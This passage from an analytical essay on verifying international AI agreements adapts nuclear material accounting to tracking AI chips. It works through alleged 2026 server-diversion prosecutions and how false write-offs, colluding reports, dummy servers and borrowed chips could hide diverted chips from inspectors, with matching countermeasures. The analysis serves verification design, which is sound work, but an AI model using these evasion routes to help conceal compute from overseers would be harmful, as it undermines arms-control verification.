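Lyman questions how the government arrived at such precise figures, since plutonium in waste and cladding is hard to measure. His objection weakens the case for treating exactly 147 kg as explained, though it doesn't show that anyone took plutonium. The ministry considered the remaining 59 kg, about 0.9% of the plutonium processed, reasonable given the errors in measurement and calculation.

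Even so, 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, so the accounts alone could not rule out diversion. The ministry also relied on inspections, surveillance and other safeguards, and the IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted material. The ministry admitted that the correction had taken too long.

### Write-offs as a hiding place for chips

If one chip disappears from each of 50 shipments, the registry lists 50 serial numbers without a location, and these losses can't be mistaken for measurement error. Detecting them doesn't require a cusum test, as long as every missing chip stays on the list until someone finds it or the verifying body accepts an explanation and closes the case.

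A patient diverter would look for explanations for missing chips that the verifying body routinely accepts. The IAEA's glossary lists the equivalent for nuclear material, overstating the amount discarded as waste. It also describes "diversion into SRD", which means hiding a loss within the expected shipper/receiver difference (SRD).

| Explanation | How it could hide a working chip | Evidence to ask for |
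|---|---|---|
| Broken in transit | The carrier damages an empty server and sells its chips | The wreck, including all eight chips |
| Dead on arrival | The receiver declares a working chip faulty | A test by someone other than the receiver |
| Returned to the maker | The receiver sends back a different chip, or nothing | The maker's own reading of the chip's identity |
| Scrapped | The holder destroys a dummy and keeps the chip | An identity check, then witnessed destruction |

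A broken chip can't attest to its identity. A diverter could buy a broken chip of the same model, copy the working chip's label onto it and hand it in instead. The draft superintelligence agreement would make this harder by keeping broken chips on the register until someone certifies their destruction, so each one would already have a recorded identity and owner. But a diverter could still use chips that broke before the register existed. For valuable or suspicious write-offs, the maker may need to examine the chip itself.

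### When false write-offs become visible

Suppose honest parties write off 0.1% of the chips they ship, and a diverter falsely writes off another 0.1%. Both rates are invented. In a shipment of 800 chips, the expected number of write-offs rises from 0.8 to 1.6.

The table again uses the Poisson distribution. For each group of shipments, the alarm threshold is the number of write-offs that brings the false alarm rate closest to 5%.

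| Shipments combined | Expected honest write-offs | Expected with diversion | Alarm at | False alarms | Detection | Chips diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3 | 5% | 22% | about 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 5% | 55% | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 16 | 13 | 6% | 81% | 8 |
| 20 | 16 | 32 | 23 | 6% | 96% | 16 |

Combining 20 shipments gives roughly a 95% chance of detecting the diversion, by which time the diverter has 16 chips. If the verifying body checked each shipment only on its own and accepted every explanation, the diverter would collect 1,600 chips from 2,000 shipments, enough to fill 200 servers.

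Combining shipments works only if the verifying body knows the honest rate, and an error in its estimate of that rate has the same effect as a biased scale. Suppose it estimates the honest rate at 0.1%, with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points. A diverter who adds 0.05 points would have about an even chance of escaping detection, however many shipments the body combined. Over 2,000 shipments, the diverter would take 800 chips. If the diverter was active from the start, the "honest" rate may already include stolen chips.

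Inspecting the written-off chips avoids this problem. In the original example, half of all write-offs are false, so a random sample of five would have a 97% chance of including at least one false write-off. If only one in 100 were false, inspectors would need to examine about 300 for a similar chance. In either case, they wouldn't need to know the honest rate, but they would need to be able to recognise a substitute.

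### Combining shipments by shipper, carrier, receiver and state

The verifying body also has to decide which shipments to combine. Suppose ten carriers each handle 20 shipments, and one carrier's staff steal chips at the rate in the example. If the verifying body combines all 200 shipments, the 16 stolen chips are added to about 160 honest write-offs, and the test has only a 36% chance of detecting the theft. If it combines only that carrier's 20 shipments, the chance is 96%.

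Since the thief could work for any of the parties, the registry should total losses separately for each shipper, carrier, receiver and state. Transfer reports already name the sites, so they would only need to add the carrier. The registry could also total losses by explanation, since a receiver with an ordinary number of write-offs might report an unusual share of them as dead on arrival.

Testing more totals produces more false alarms. With a 5% false alarm rate, testing 200 honest parties would produce about ten each time. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5%, the registry would have to set each party's limit so high that an honest party reached it only once in 4,000 tests. Detecting the diverter would then take about 45 shipments instead of 20, by which time about 36 chips would be gone. It may be better to keep the lower limits and respond to an alarm by examining a few written-off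 chips, which costs much less than a full investigation.

A diverter with access to many companies could spread the thefts so that no party stood out. Suppose 100 receivers each get 20 shipments a year, and the diverter takes 160 chips in total, fewer than two per receiver. About 12 receivers would reach the alarm level of 23 write-offs, compared with about six in a year without theft, but inspectors couldn't tell from these counts who was responsible.

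The total for all the receivers would be more revealing, because it would rise by 160, from an expected 1,600 to 1,760, which is four times the normal random variation of 40. Burr and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated losses from a reprocessing plant with 14 streams of data. The average score across the streams was better than the highest score at detecting a loss spread across the plant, though the highest score was better at detecting a loss from one place.

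But 160 chips would raise the total by only 10%, so the verifying body would need to know the honest rate to within about 3% to have a 95% chance of detecting the change. A faulty production batch or a new type of packaging could easily shift the rate by more than that. Examining write-offs at random would again be more reliable, since about one in 11 would be false and inspectors would need to examine 32 for a 95% chance of including a false one.

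Few thieves could reach 100 receivers, but a government that controlled or pressured its companies might. Adding up losses by state could then reveal the thefts, even if no company's total looked unusual. A government that could also use companies in other states would be harder to detect this way.

### How many chips would be significant?

Whether 1,600 missing chips matter depends on the significant quantity. For chips, that quantity would have to be based on the computing needed for a prohibited AI project, and there is no agreement on how much that is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) avoids a precise definition of "large-scale" computing because one might wrongly suggest that a specific quantity is known to be especially significant.

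One approach is to start from a limit on training. AI developers measure the computation in a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. If C is the limit, v the speed of one chip, u the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice and T the time available, the number of chips needed is:

- N = C/(v × u × T)

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If it runs at half that rate for a year, it completes about 1.6 × 10^22 operations.

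*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Four of them set limits on training: the draft superintelligence agreement, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table converts these limits into numbers of H100s and shows how long the diverter in the example would need to collect that many at 1,600 a year.

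| Proposal | Training prohibited above | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence agreement | 10^24 FLOP | about 63 | two weeks |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | about 630 | five months |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | about 63,000 | 40 years |

The figures vary by a factor of 1,000, mainly because the proposals differ on which AI systems are too dangerous to build. The figures also depend on the choice of one year as the training time, since a developer with half as many chips could train for twice as long.

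*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also requires approval and monitoring for training above 10^22 FLOP, which a single H100 could reach in about eight months. The agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for an unmonitored cluster is therefore a compromise. Sixteen H100s would need about four years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* would start regulating clusters at a speed equivalent to about 100 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* would start at about 1,000.

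Another way to set a significant quantity is to ask how large a hidden data centre other methods would miss. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find facilities with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 MW and need distinctive cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a shipping container. The chip accounts have to cover what satellites can't see, so a significant quantity should be no more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Even that may be too high, because the estimate rests on one analysis and a state that tried to conceal its data centre might hide more.

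The parties could also compare the computing power of the missing chips with what anyone can buy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that 100 high-end gaming GPUs match the computing power of 33 H100s, so about 50 would match the draft agreement's cluster limit of 16 H100s. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers perfect coverage of existing chips very difficult, but expects that states could reduce the unaccounted-for computing power to about what such marginal sources provide. If an agreement leaves gaming GPUs unregulated, tracing the last 16 missing H100s may add little security.

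The choice of significant quantity would determine how strictly the registry has to treat write-offs. If it were 63,000 chips, yearly totals and occasional examinations might be enough. If it were 63 chips, the 1,600 honest write-offs in the example would amount to 25 significant quantities a year, and someone would have to examine nearly every written-off chip.

This qualifies two more optimistic views. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that random audits would probably be enough to find evidence of diversion, because a data centre for frontier training needs many chips. That is reasonable if the significant quantity is in the thousands. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to remain effective even if a violation requires fewer chips, though they acknowledge that stealing enough chips in transit would become easier. Their conclusion holds for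 missing chips that stay on the list, but is less convincing for chips that a registry writes off without examining them.

### Why the figure would fall over time

A limit counted in chips would go out of date as newer chips do more work, so the parties should set it in H100-equivalents. If a new model is four times as fast as an H100, a limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents is only 250 chips. A diverter who kept stealing one chip in 1,000 would gain computing power four times as fast as with H100s.

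Better algorithms would lower the limit even if it is measured in H100-equivalents. The draft superintelligence agreement notes that the capability of models trained with a fixed amount of computation is increasing rapidly. It would restrict some AI research partly for this reason, and would let the parties change its training limits. Koopmanschap and Barten write that developers are also learning to train models over slower connections, which would let them combine small groups of chips at different sites.

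Protracted diversion is more dangerous when the significant quantity falls over time, because the diverter reaches it sooner. Suppose the significant quantity starts at 1,000 H100-equivalents and a diverter takes 50 a year. If that quantity never changed, the diverter would need 20 years to reach it. If better algorithms halved the quantity every year, it would be 125 after three years, and the diverter would have 150.

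The registry would therefore have to total its past losses again whenever the parties lowered the limit. The total should include unresolved cases and unexamined write-offs, even from years when losing so few chips seemed harmless.

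## Records that agree although the chips are gone

Comparing two reports exposes a lie only if the other party tells the truth. If the shipper and receiver of the 800 hypothetical chips agree beforehand to report 800, their reports will match even if the crates held 792. With T for the true quantity and x for the amount that both parties add:

- S = T + x
- R = T + x
- D = S − R = 0

A shared calibration error cancels out in the nuclear shipper/receiver difference in the same way. But these errors are usually small, whereas the parties can make x as large as they like.

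A buyer normally has reason to report a shortfall, but not if the buyer is a front for someone else and the seller's staff profit from the sale. Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan allege such arrangements in two cases from 2026. One defendant has pleaded guilty to conspiracy, but most of the detail comes from indictments.

### The Supermicro prosecution

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds AI servers. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer".

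According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers that were really for customers in China. False papers named Company-1 as the end user. Supermicro delivered the servers through Taiwan, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, but that figure covers all its purchases and may overstate how much reached China. Prosecutors value the servers diverted from late April to mid-May 2025 at $510 million or more.

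As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance team held up shipments and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, says that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. He also allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. In August 2025 the team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the auditors were looking at non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China.

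The US Commerce Department inspected Company-1's stock that December. The day before the visit, a surveillance camera allegedly filmed Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummy servers. Sun then answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm, according to the indictment.

Sun pleaded guilty in federal court in Manhattan on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, lists four counts of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment had charged each defendant with only the first three. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, but Reuters had reported the plea a month earlier. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

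*Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant, and has said that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Sun admitted his own guilt on the four counts, but his plea does not establish that the other two men are guilty. News reports after the plea still attributed the claims about dummy servers and moved stickers to the indictment, so those details remain allegations.

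### The Taiwan indictment

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, brought charges involving 130 Supermicro servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counts eight defendants, while Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) counts nine. The counts differ because, according to Taipei Times (2026), eight people face charges over the exports and a ninth faces charges in a related case about money taken from a distributor. Another suspect, who ran the company that bought the servers, was still at large and had not been indicted.

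The eight face charges of forgery and breach of trust because exporting advanced chips to China is not in itself a crime in Taiwan, as Domino Theory points out. In mid-November, SETN's *高階AI晶片外流中國！台籍資深經理被收押 輝達被爆曾求助台灣官員* (2026) still described the nine as indicted and mentioned no verdict.

Nvidia and Supermicro had rules that should have prevented the sale. Buyers had to be on Nvidia's approved list, document the end user and promise not to resell. Large orders also required a site inspection. English-language reports give the threshold as "more than eight" servers, but the Chinese wording in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026) means eight or more. An order of 130 would require an inspection under either reading.

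The buyer, Flying Tiger Technology, claimed that it would install the servers at a data centre run by Chief Telecom. Prosecutors say the defendants knew that the site had too little power and bandwidth. An Nvidia manager allegedly told his superiors by email that the required checks were complete, and Supermicro then agreed to the sale. The servers came in three deliveries:

| Delivery | Servers | What happened, according to prosecutors |
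|---|---|---|
| First and second | 2 + 64 | 50 went to China through Indonesia and 16 went directly |
| Third | 64 | 8 went through Japan and Hong Kong; Taiwanese customs stopped 56 bound for Japan |
| Total | 130 | 74 reached China and 56 stayed in Taiwan |

The 74 servers allegedly brought in $21.2 million in illicit proceeds, or about $287,000 each, which was enough to share among several people. The eight defendants worked for seven companies, including the chip maker, the server maker, a distributor, the data centre and a customs broker. According to 王's account of the charges, one Supermicro manager hinted to another that he knew the servers were going to China, and the other man gave him a share to keep the scheme secret. Requiring another signature from a company involved in the sale might not have helped, because the signer could have been paid too.

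### Which records would have exposed the diversions

According to prosecutors, the servers in the Supermicro case reached Company-1, and at least the first 66 in the Taiwan case reached Flying Tiger. If a chip registry had covered these sales, the shipper and receiver could have filed accurate lists that matched line by line, but the registry would have had no report of the onward shipment to China.

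| Check | Supermicro case | Taiwan case |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing both transfer reports | Pass | Pass |
| Reading labels | Probably pass, if the dummies carried the right stickers | Pass while the servers were at the site |
| Attestation at receipt | Pass, if Company-1 connected the servers before sending them on | Pass, if the buyer connected them |
| Later inventory with attestation at the site | Fail | Fail |
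| Comparison with the site's power supply | Fail if Company-1 claimed to be running the servers; no help for boxed stock | Fail before the sale |

In the Supermicro case, if every server on display was a replica, an auditor could have exposed the dummies by plugging in any one of them. Even if half had been genuine, a random sample of five would almost certainly have included a replica. The August count of 2,107 was precise, but it included anything that looked like a server.

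A live test during the site visit would have been less useful in Taiwan. According to Mirror Weekly's *盜賣晶片藏鏡人／真機房一招騙稽查* (2026), a magazine report republished by the broadcaster SETN, Flying Tiger stored the second delivery of 64 servers at Chief Telecom in March and pretended that this was their final destination. Working cables and indicator lights fooled even experts, according to the headline. These were real servers in a real data centre, so their chips could have given valid attestations that day. An inspector would have had to return after the servers left to find them missing.

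The power supply was an earlier warning sign. Mirror Weekly reports that Chief Telecom's quotation originally allowed for 100 kW, and that a Supermicro manager changed this to 1.3 MW before passing it to the Nvidia manager. The altered figure allows 10 kW for each of the 130 servers, a rate at which the original 100 kW would have run only ten. A reviewer who saw the original quotation could have rejected the order before any server left the factory, but would have found nothing wrong with the altered one. Reviewers therefore need a power figure from someone outside the sale, such as the electricity company.

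At 10 kW each, the 2,107 servers in the Supermicro count would need about 21 MW. Company-1 could have answered that the servers were still in boxes and needed no power. A chip agreement could address this by limiting how long servers may stay in storage. After 60 days, say, the holder would have to install them or connect a random selection to an inspector's test bench.

Payment records might also have helped in Taiwan. Prosecutors say the Nvidia manager hid that Flying Tiger was short of money and that the payment came from a Chinese company. Domino Theory, citing Digitimes, reports that selling through a listed distributor kept Supermicro from looking into the source of the money.

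Customs officials stopped the 56 servers after noticing irregularities, but 74 others had already left. A registry could automate part of this check by comparing export declarations with its list of installed servers. If a server that should be running in Taipei appeared on a declaration for Japan, the registry could alert customs before the flight. But SETN's November report describes forged export documents that disguised the goods' origin, and a false description of the cargo would defeat an automatic comparison unless officials opened the crates.

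### How nuclear inspectors test an operator's figures

Nuclear inspectors must allow for the possibility that an operator falsified all its accounts. *Nuclear material accountancy and data verification (the muf-d-problem)*, a conference paper from the Bundeswehr University in Munich, describes the usual procedure, in which the operator produces all the data for the material balance and the inspectors check them with independent measurements. If the inspectors find no significant differences, they close the balance using the operator's figures.

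This involves a D-test, which compares the operator's data with the inspectors' measurements, and a MUF-test, which examines the material unaccounted for (MUF). The formulas below use D_V (V for verification) for the D in the D-test, to distinguish it from the shipper/receiver difference.

Inspectors can't usually measure everything, so they measure a random sample of each group of containers and scale up the result. For a group of N containers:

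- estimated overstatement = N × average of (operator's figure − inspector's figure)

They then combine the groups with the same signs as in the material balance:

- D_V = overstatement of opening stock + overstatement of receipts − overstatement of shipments − overstatement of closing stock
- corrected balance = MUF − D_V

Suppose an operator should have 200 kg of plutonium in 100 containers but has removed 80 g from each, or 8 kg in total, which is one significant quantity. It still reports 2 kg per container, so its closing stock appears to be 200 kg and MUF is zero. The inspectors measure ten containers, find 1.92 kg in each, and estimate that the operator has overstated its stock by 100 × 0.08 = 8 kg. Closing stock is subtracted in the balance, so D_V is −8 kg and the corrected balance is 0 − (−8) = 8 kg, the amount removed.

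A diverter could also split the loss, leaving 4 kg visible in MUF and hiding the other 4 kg with false figures. Each test alone would then have only 4 kg to detect, but MUF − D_V would still contain all 8 kg.

The advantage depends on the size of the measurement errors. Suppose MUF has a standard error of 3 kg and D_V has one of 5 kg. The operator's measurement errors enter both figures and cancel in the subtraction, so the corrected balance has a standard error of √(25 − 9) = 4 kg. With a false alarm rate of 5%, a test of the corrected balance has a 64% chance of detecting the split loss of 8 kg. If the inspectors ran the D-test and MUF-test separately, they would have to set each test's false alarm rate at about 2.5% to keep the overall rate at 5%. Together, the two tests would have at most a 39% chance of detecting the same loss.

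Separate tests do better against a thief who falsifies nothing. All 8 kg would then show up in MUF, and the MUF-test alone would detect the loss about 76% of the time. The choice of method therefore depends partly on how the inspectors expect the operator to cheat, which is why the Munich paper analyses both tests and their combination under a fixed overall false alarm probability.

### Applying the correction to chips

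Each item on the holder's list is either the declared chip or something else, so an inspector can estimate the overstatement without weighing anything. The estimate is the number of listed items multiplied by the share of sampled items that aren't the declared chip.

Suppose a data centre lists 100 servers with 800 chips, but 20 of the servers are dummies. Its books and its own stock count both show 800 chips, so none appear to be missing. An inspector tests ten servers chosen at random and finds two dummies. This suggests that 100 × 2/10 = 20 of the servers are dummies, so the stock count is too high by an estimated 160 chips, and correcting it leaves 160 chips unaccounted for.

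The sample is so small that the true number of dummies could be far from 20. This matters less than it would for plutonium, because a single proven dummy is enough reason to test every server. The estimate mainly helps the verifying body decide how many people to send.

The correction works only if the inspector's reading is independent of the holder. In the August audit, Supermicro's team allegedly counted objects that Company-1 had placed in the warehouse. If Company-1's books also listed 2,107 servers, MUF and the difference between the books and the auditors' count would both have been zero. Reading the stickers would not have helped if Company-1 had attached them. The inspector needs a reading that the holder can't easily fake, such as an attestation made with the outside network disconnected.

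The person taking the reading must also be independent. In Taiwan, the two companies with an interest in the sale were responsible for the site inspection, and one of their managers allegedly vouched for it. In the Supermicro case, EconoTimes reports an allegation that one auditor was staying with a buyer. A verifying body could choose its inspectors at random shortly before each visit, send them in pairs from rival states and pay for their accommodation.

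### One state at both ends

Two companies that collude have to deceive their governments. But for a domestic transfer, a government that wants to hide chips can tell both sites what to report and punish anyone who reveals the deception.

The state still has to account for every chip it declared earlier. Suppose sites A and B in one state each hold 1,000 declared chips. A is supposed to send 800 to B, but the state takes 80 of them on the way.

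| What both sites report | A's books | A's real stock | B's books | B's real stock | Total shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 chips moved | 200 | 200 | 1,800 | 1,720 | 80 |
| 720 chips moved | 280 | 200 | 1,720 | 1,720 | 80 |

The sites can choose where the shortage appears by agreeing on a false number, but they can't remove it. Inspectors who checked both sites would still find 80 chips missing in total, even though the transfer reports agreed. This limits what a state gains from controlling both sites, but only if the chips were on the register to begin with, because the balance can't reveal a chip that the state made in secret and never declared.

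A state could hide the shortage from inspectors in several ways. It could write off the 80 chips as broken or replace them with dummies. It could also keep the chips permanently "in transit" by reporting a new transfer whenever an inspection was due. To prevent this, the verifying body could set a deadline for every journey and ban new transfers during an inventory.

The state could also borrow chips from A while inspectors visit B. Identifiers make this much harder than it is with plutonium, because a chip from A can't sign with the key of a chip that belongs at B. But the state could bring back the 80 missing chips for the visit and remove them afterwards.

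International transfers are safer in this respect if the two states are rivals, since neither wants the other to have hidden chips, but allies might cover for each other. If two allied states agreed to report the same false transfer, the verifying body would have to draw up a single balance for both countries, as it would for sites A and B.

### Witnessing receipts

The verifying body can send inspectors to the receiving site. In the hypothetical shipment, the inspectors would watch staff open the crates on day 17, then scan the labels using the inspectors' own equipment. They could seal the servers until installation on day 30, then collect the first attestations themselves. The registry would then have a starting list that did not depend on the honesty of the shipper, the receiver or their governments.

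If two inspectors spent three days on each of 2,000 shipments a year, witnessing every receipt would take 12,000 inspector-days, or about 55 full-time inspectors working 220 days each, not counting travel. Witnessing a random 10% would take five or six inspectors, but a false receipt would then have a 90% chance of going unwitnessed. The verifying body could choose domestic transfers more often, because it has less reason to trust two reports from the same government. The 14 days' notice in the draft superintelligence agreement would leave time to arrange a visit, but the verifying body should not tell the parties which shipments it has chosen until the crates arrive.

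Witnessing a delivery also doesn't establish that the chips stay where they were delivered. According to prosecutors, genuine servers did arrive at Company-1, so inspectors who met every delivery would have had to return later to discover that the servers were gone.

### Surprise inventories

If a receiver files a truthful report on day 18 and sells the chips on day 40, the report remains correct. The verifying body can discover the diversion only by checking the stock again.

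Advance notice weakens such a check. Sun and the others allegedly prepared the dummy servers the day before the Commerce Department's visit. With only a few hours' warning, they might not have finished moving the stickers. But a holder could keep dummies ready all year, so a surprise visit also has to include a live test.

Random timing leaves some diversions undiscovered for long periods. If a site has a one in 12 chance of a visit each month, a holder who removes chips has about a 35% chance of seeing no inspector for a year, and about a 12% chance of seeing none for two years. A government can also delay visas or keep inspectors waiting at the gate while staff bring chips back, so an agreement would need to set a time limit for entry and treat a refusal as a failed inspection.

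Diverted chips may need to be away only briefly. At the speeds assumed earlier, 800 H100s could reach the draft agreement's training limit of 10^24 operations in about four weeks. A state could lend the chips to a secret project and return them before the next annual inventory, with every identifier in place.

### Repeated attestation

Having the chips attest every week would shorten that gap at much lower cost than visits. If the 800 chips went to a secret site with no outside connection, they would stop replying, and the verifying body would know within seven days. Company-1's dummies would have failed their first attestation.

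A secret site that does have a connection is harder to detect, because the holder can forward the challenges there, and timing the replies would not reveal a move across town. Some chips that are where they were declared will also miss a week of challenges because of repairs or network faults, and a holder could claim such faults repeatedly. The verifying body would have to limit how many of these absences it accepts and check the affected servers on its next visit.

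An independent electricity meter can support the attestations, though it is better at detecting the removal of most of the servers than a small theft. A site that claims to run 100 servers at 10 kW each should draw about 1 MW for the servers alone when they are busy. If 90 of them were elsewhere, the other 10 would draw only 100 kW, though the holder could run heaters to make up the difference. One missing server would reduce the load by 1%, which ordinary changes in workload could easily hide.

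Cameras could also help between visits. The US Justice Department has published stills that it says show Sun and another broker preparing the dummy servers. If the verifying body had its own tamper-resistant cameras at storage sites, it might see crates leaving before an inspector arrived. Data-centre owners would probably object to cameras that could reveal their customers or equipment, so the parties might limit the cameras to loading bays and storage areas. A camera at a loading bay can show that a crate left on a day when the holder reported no transfer, though it can't identify the chips inside.
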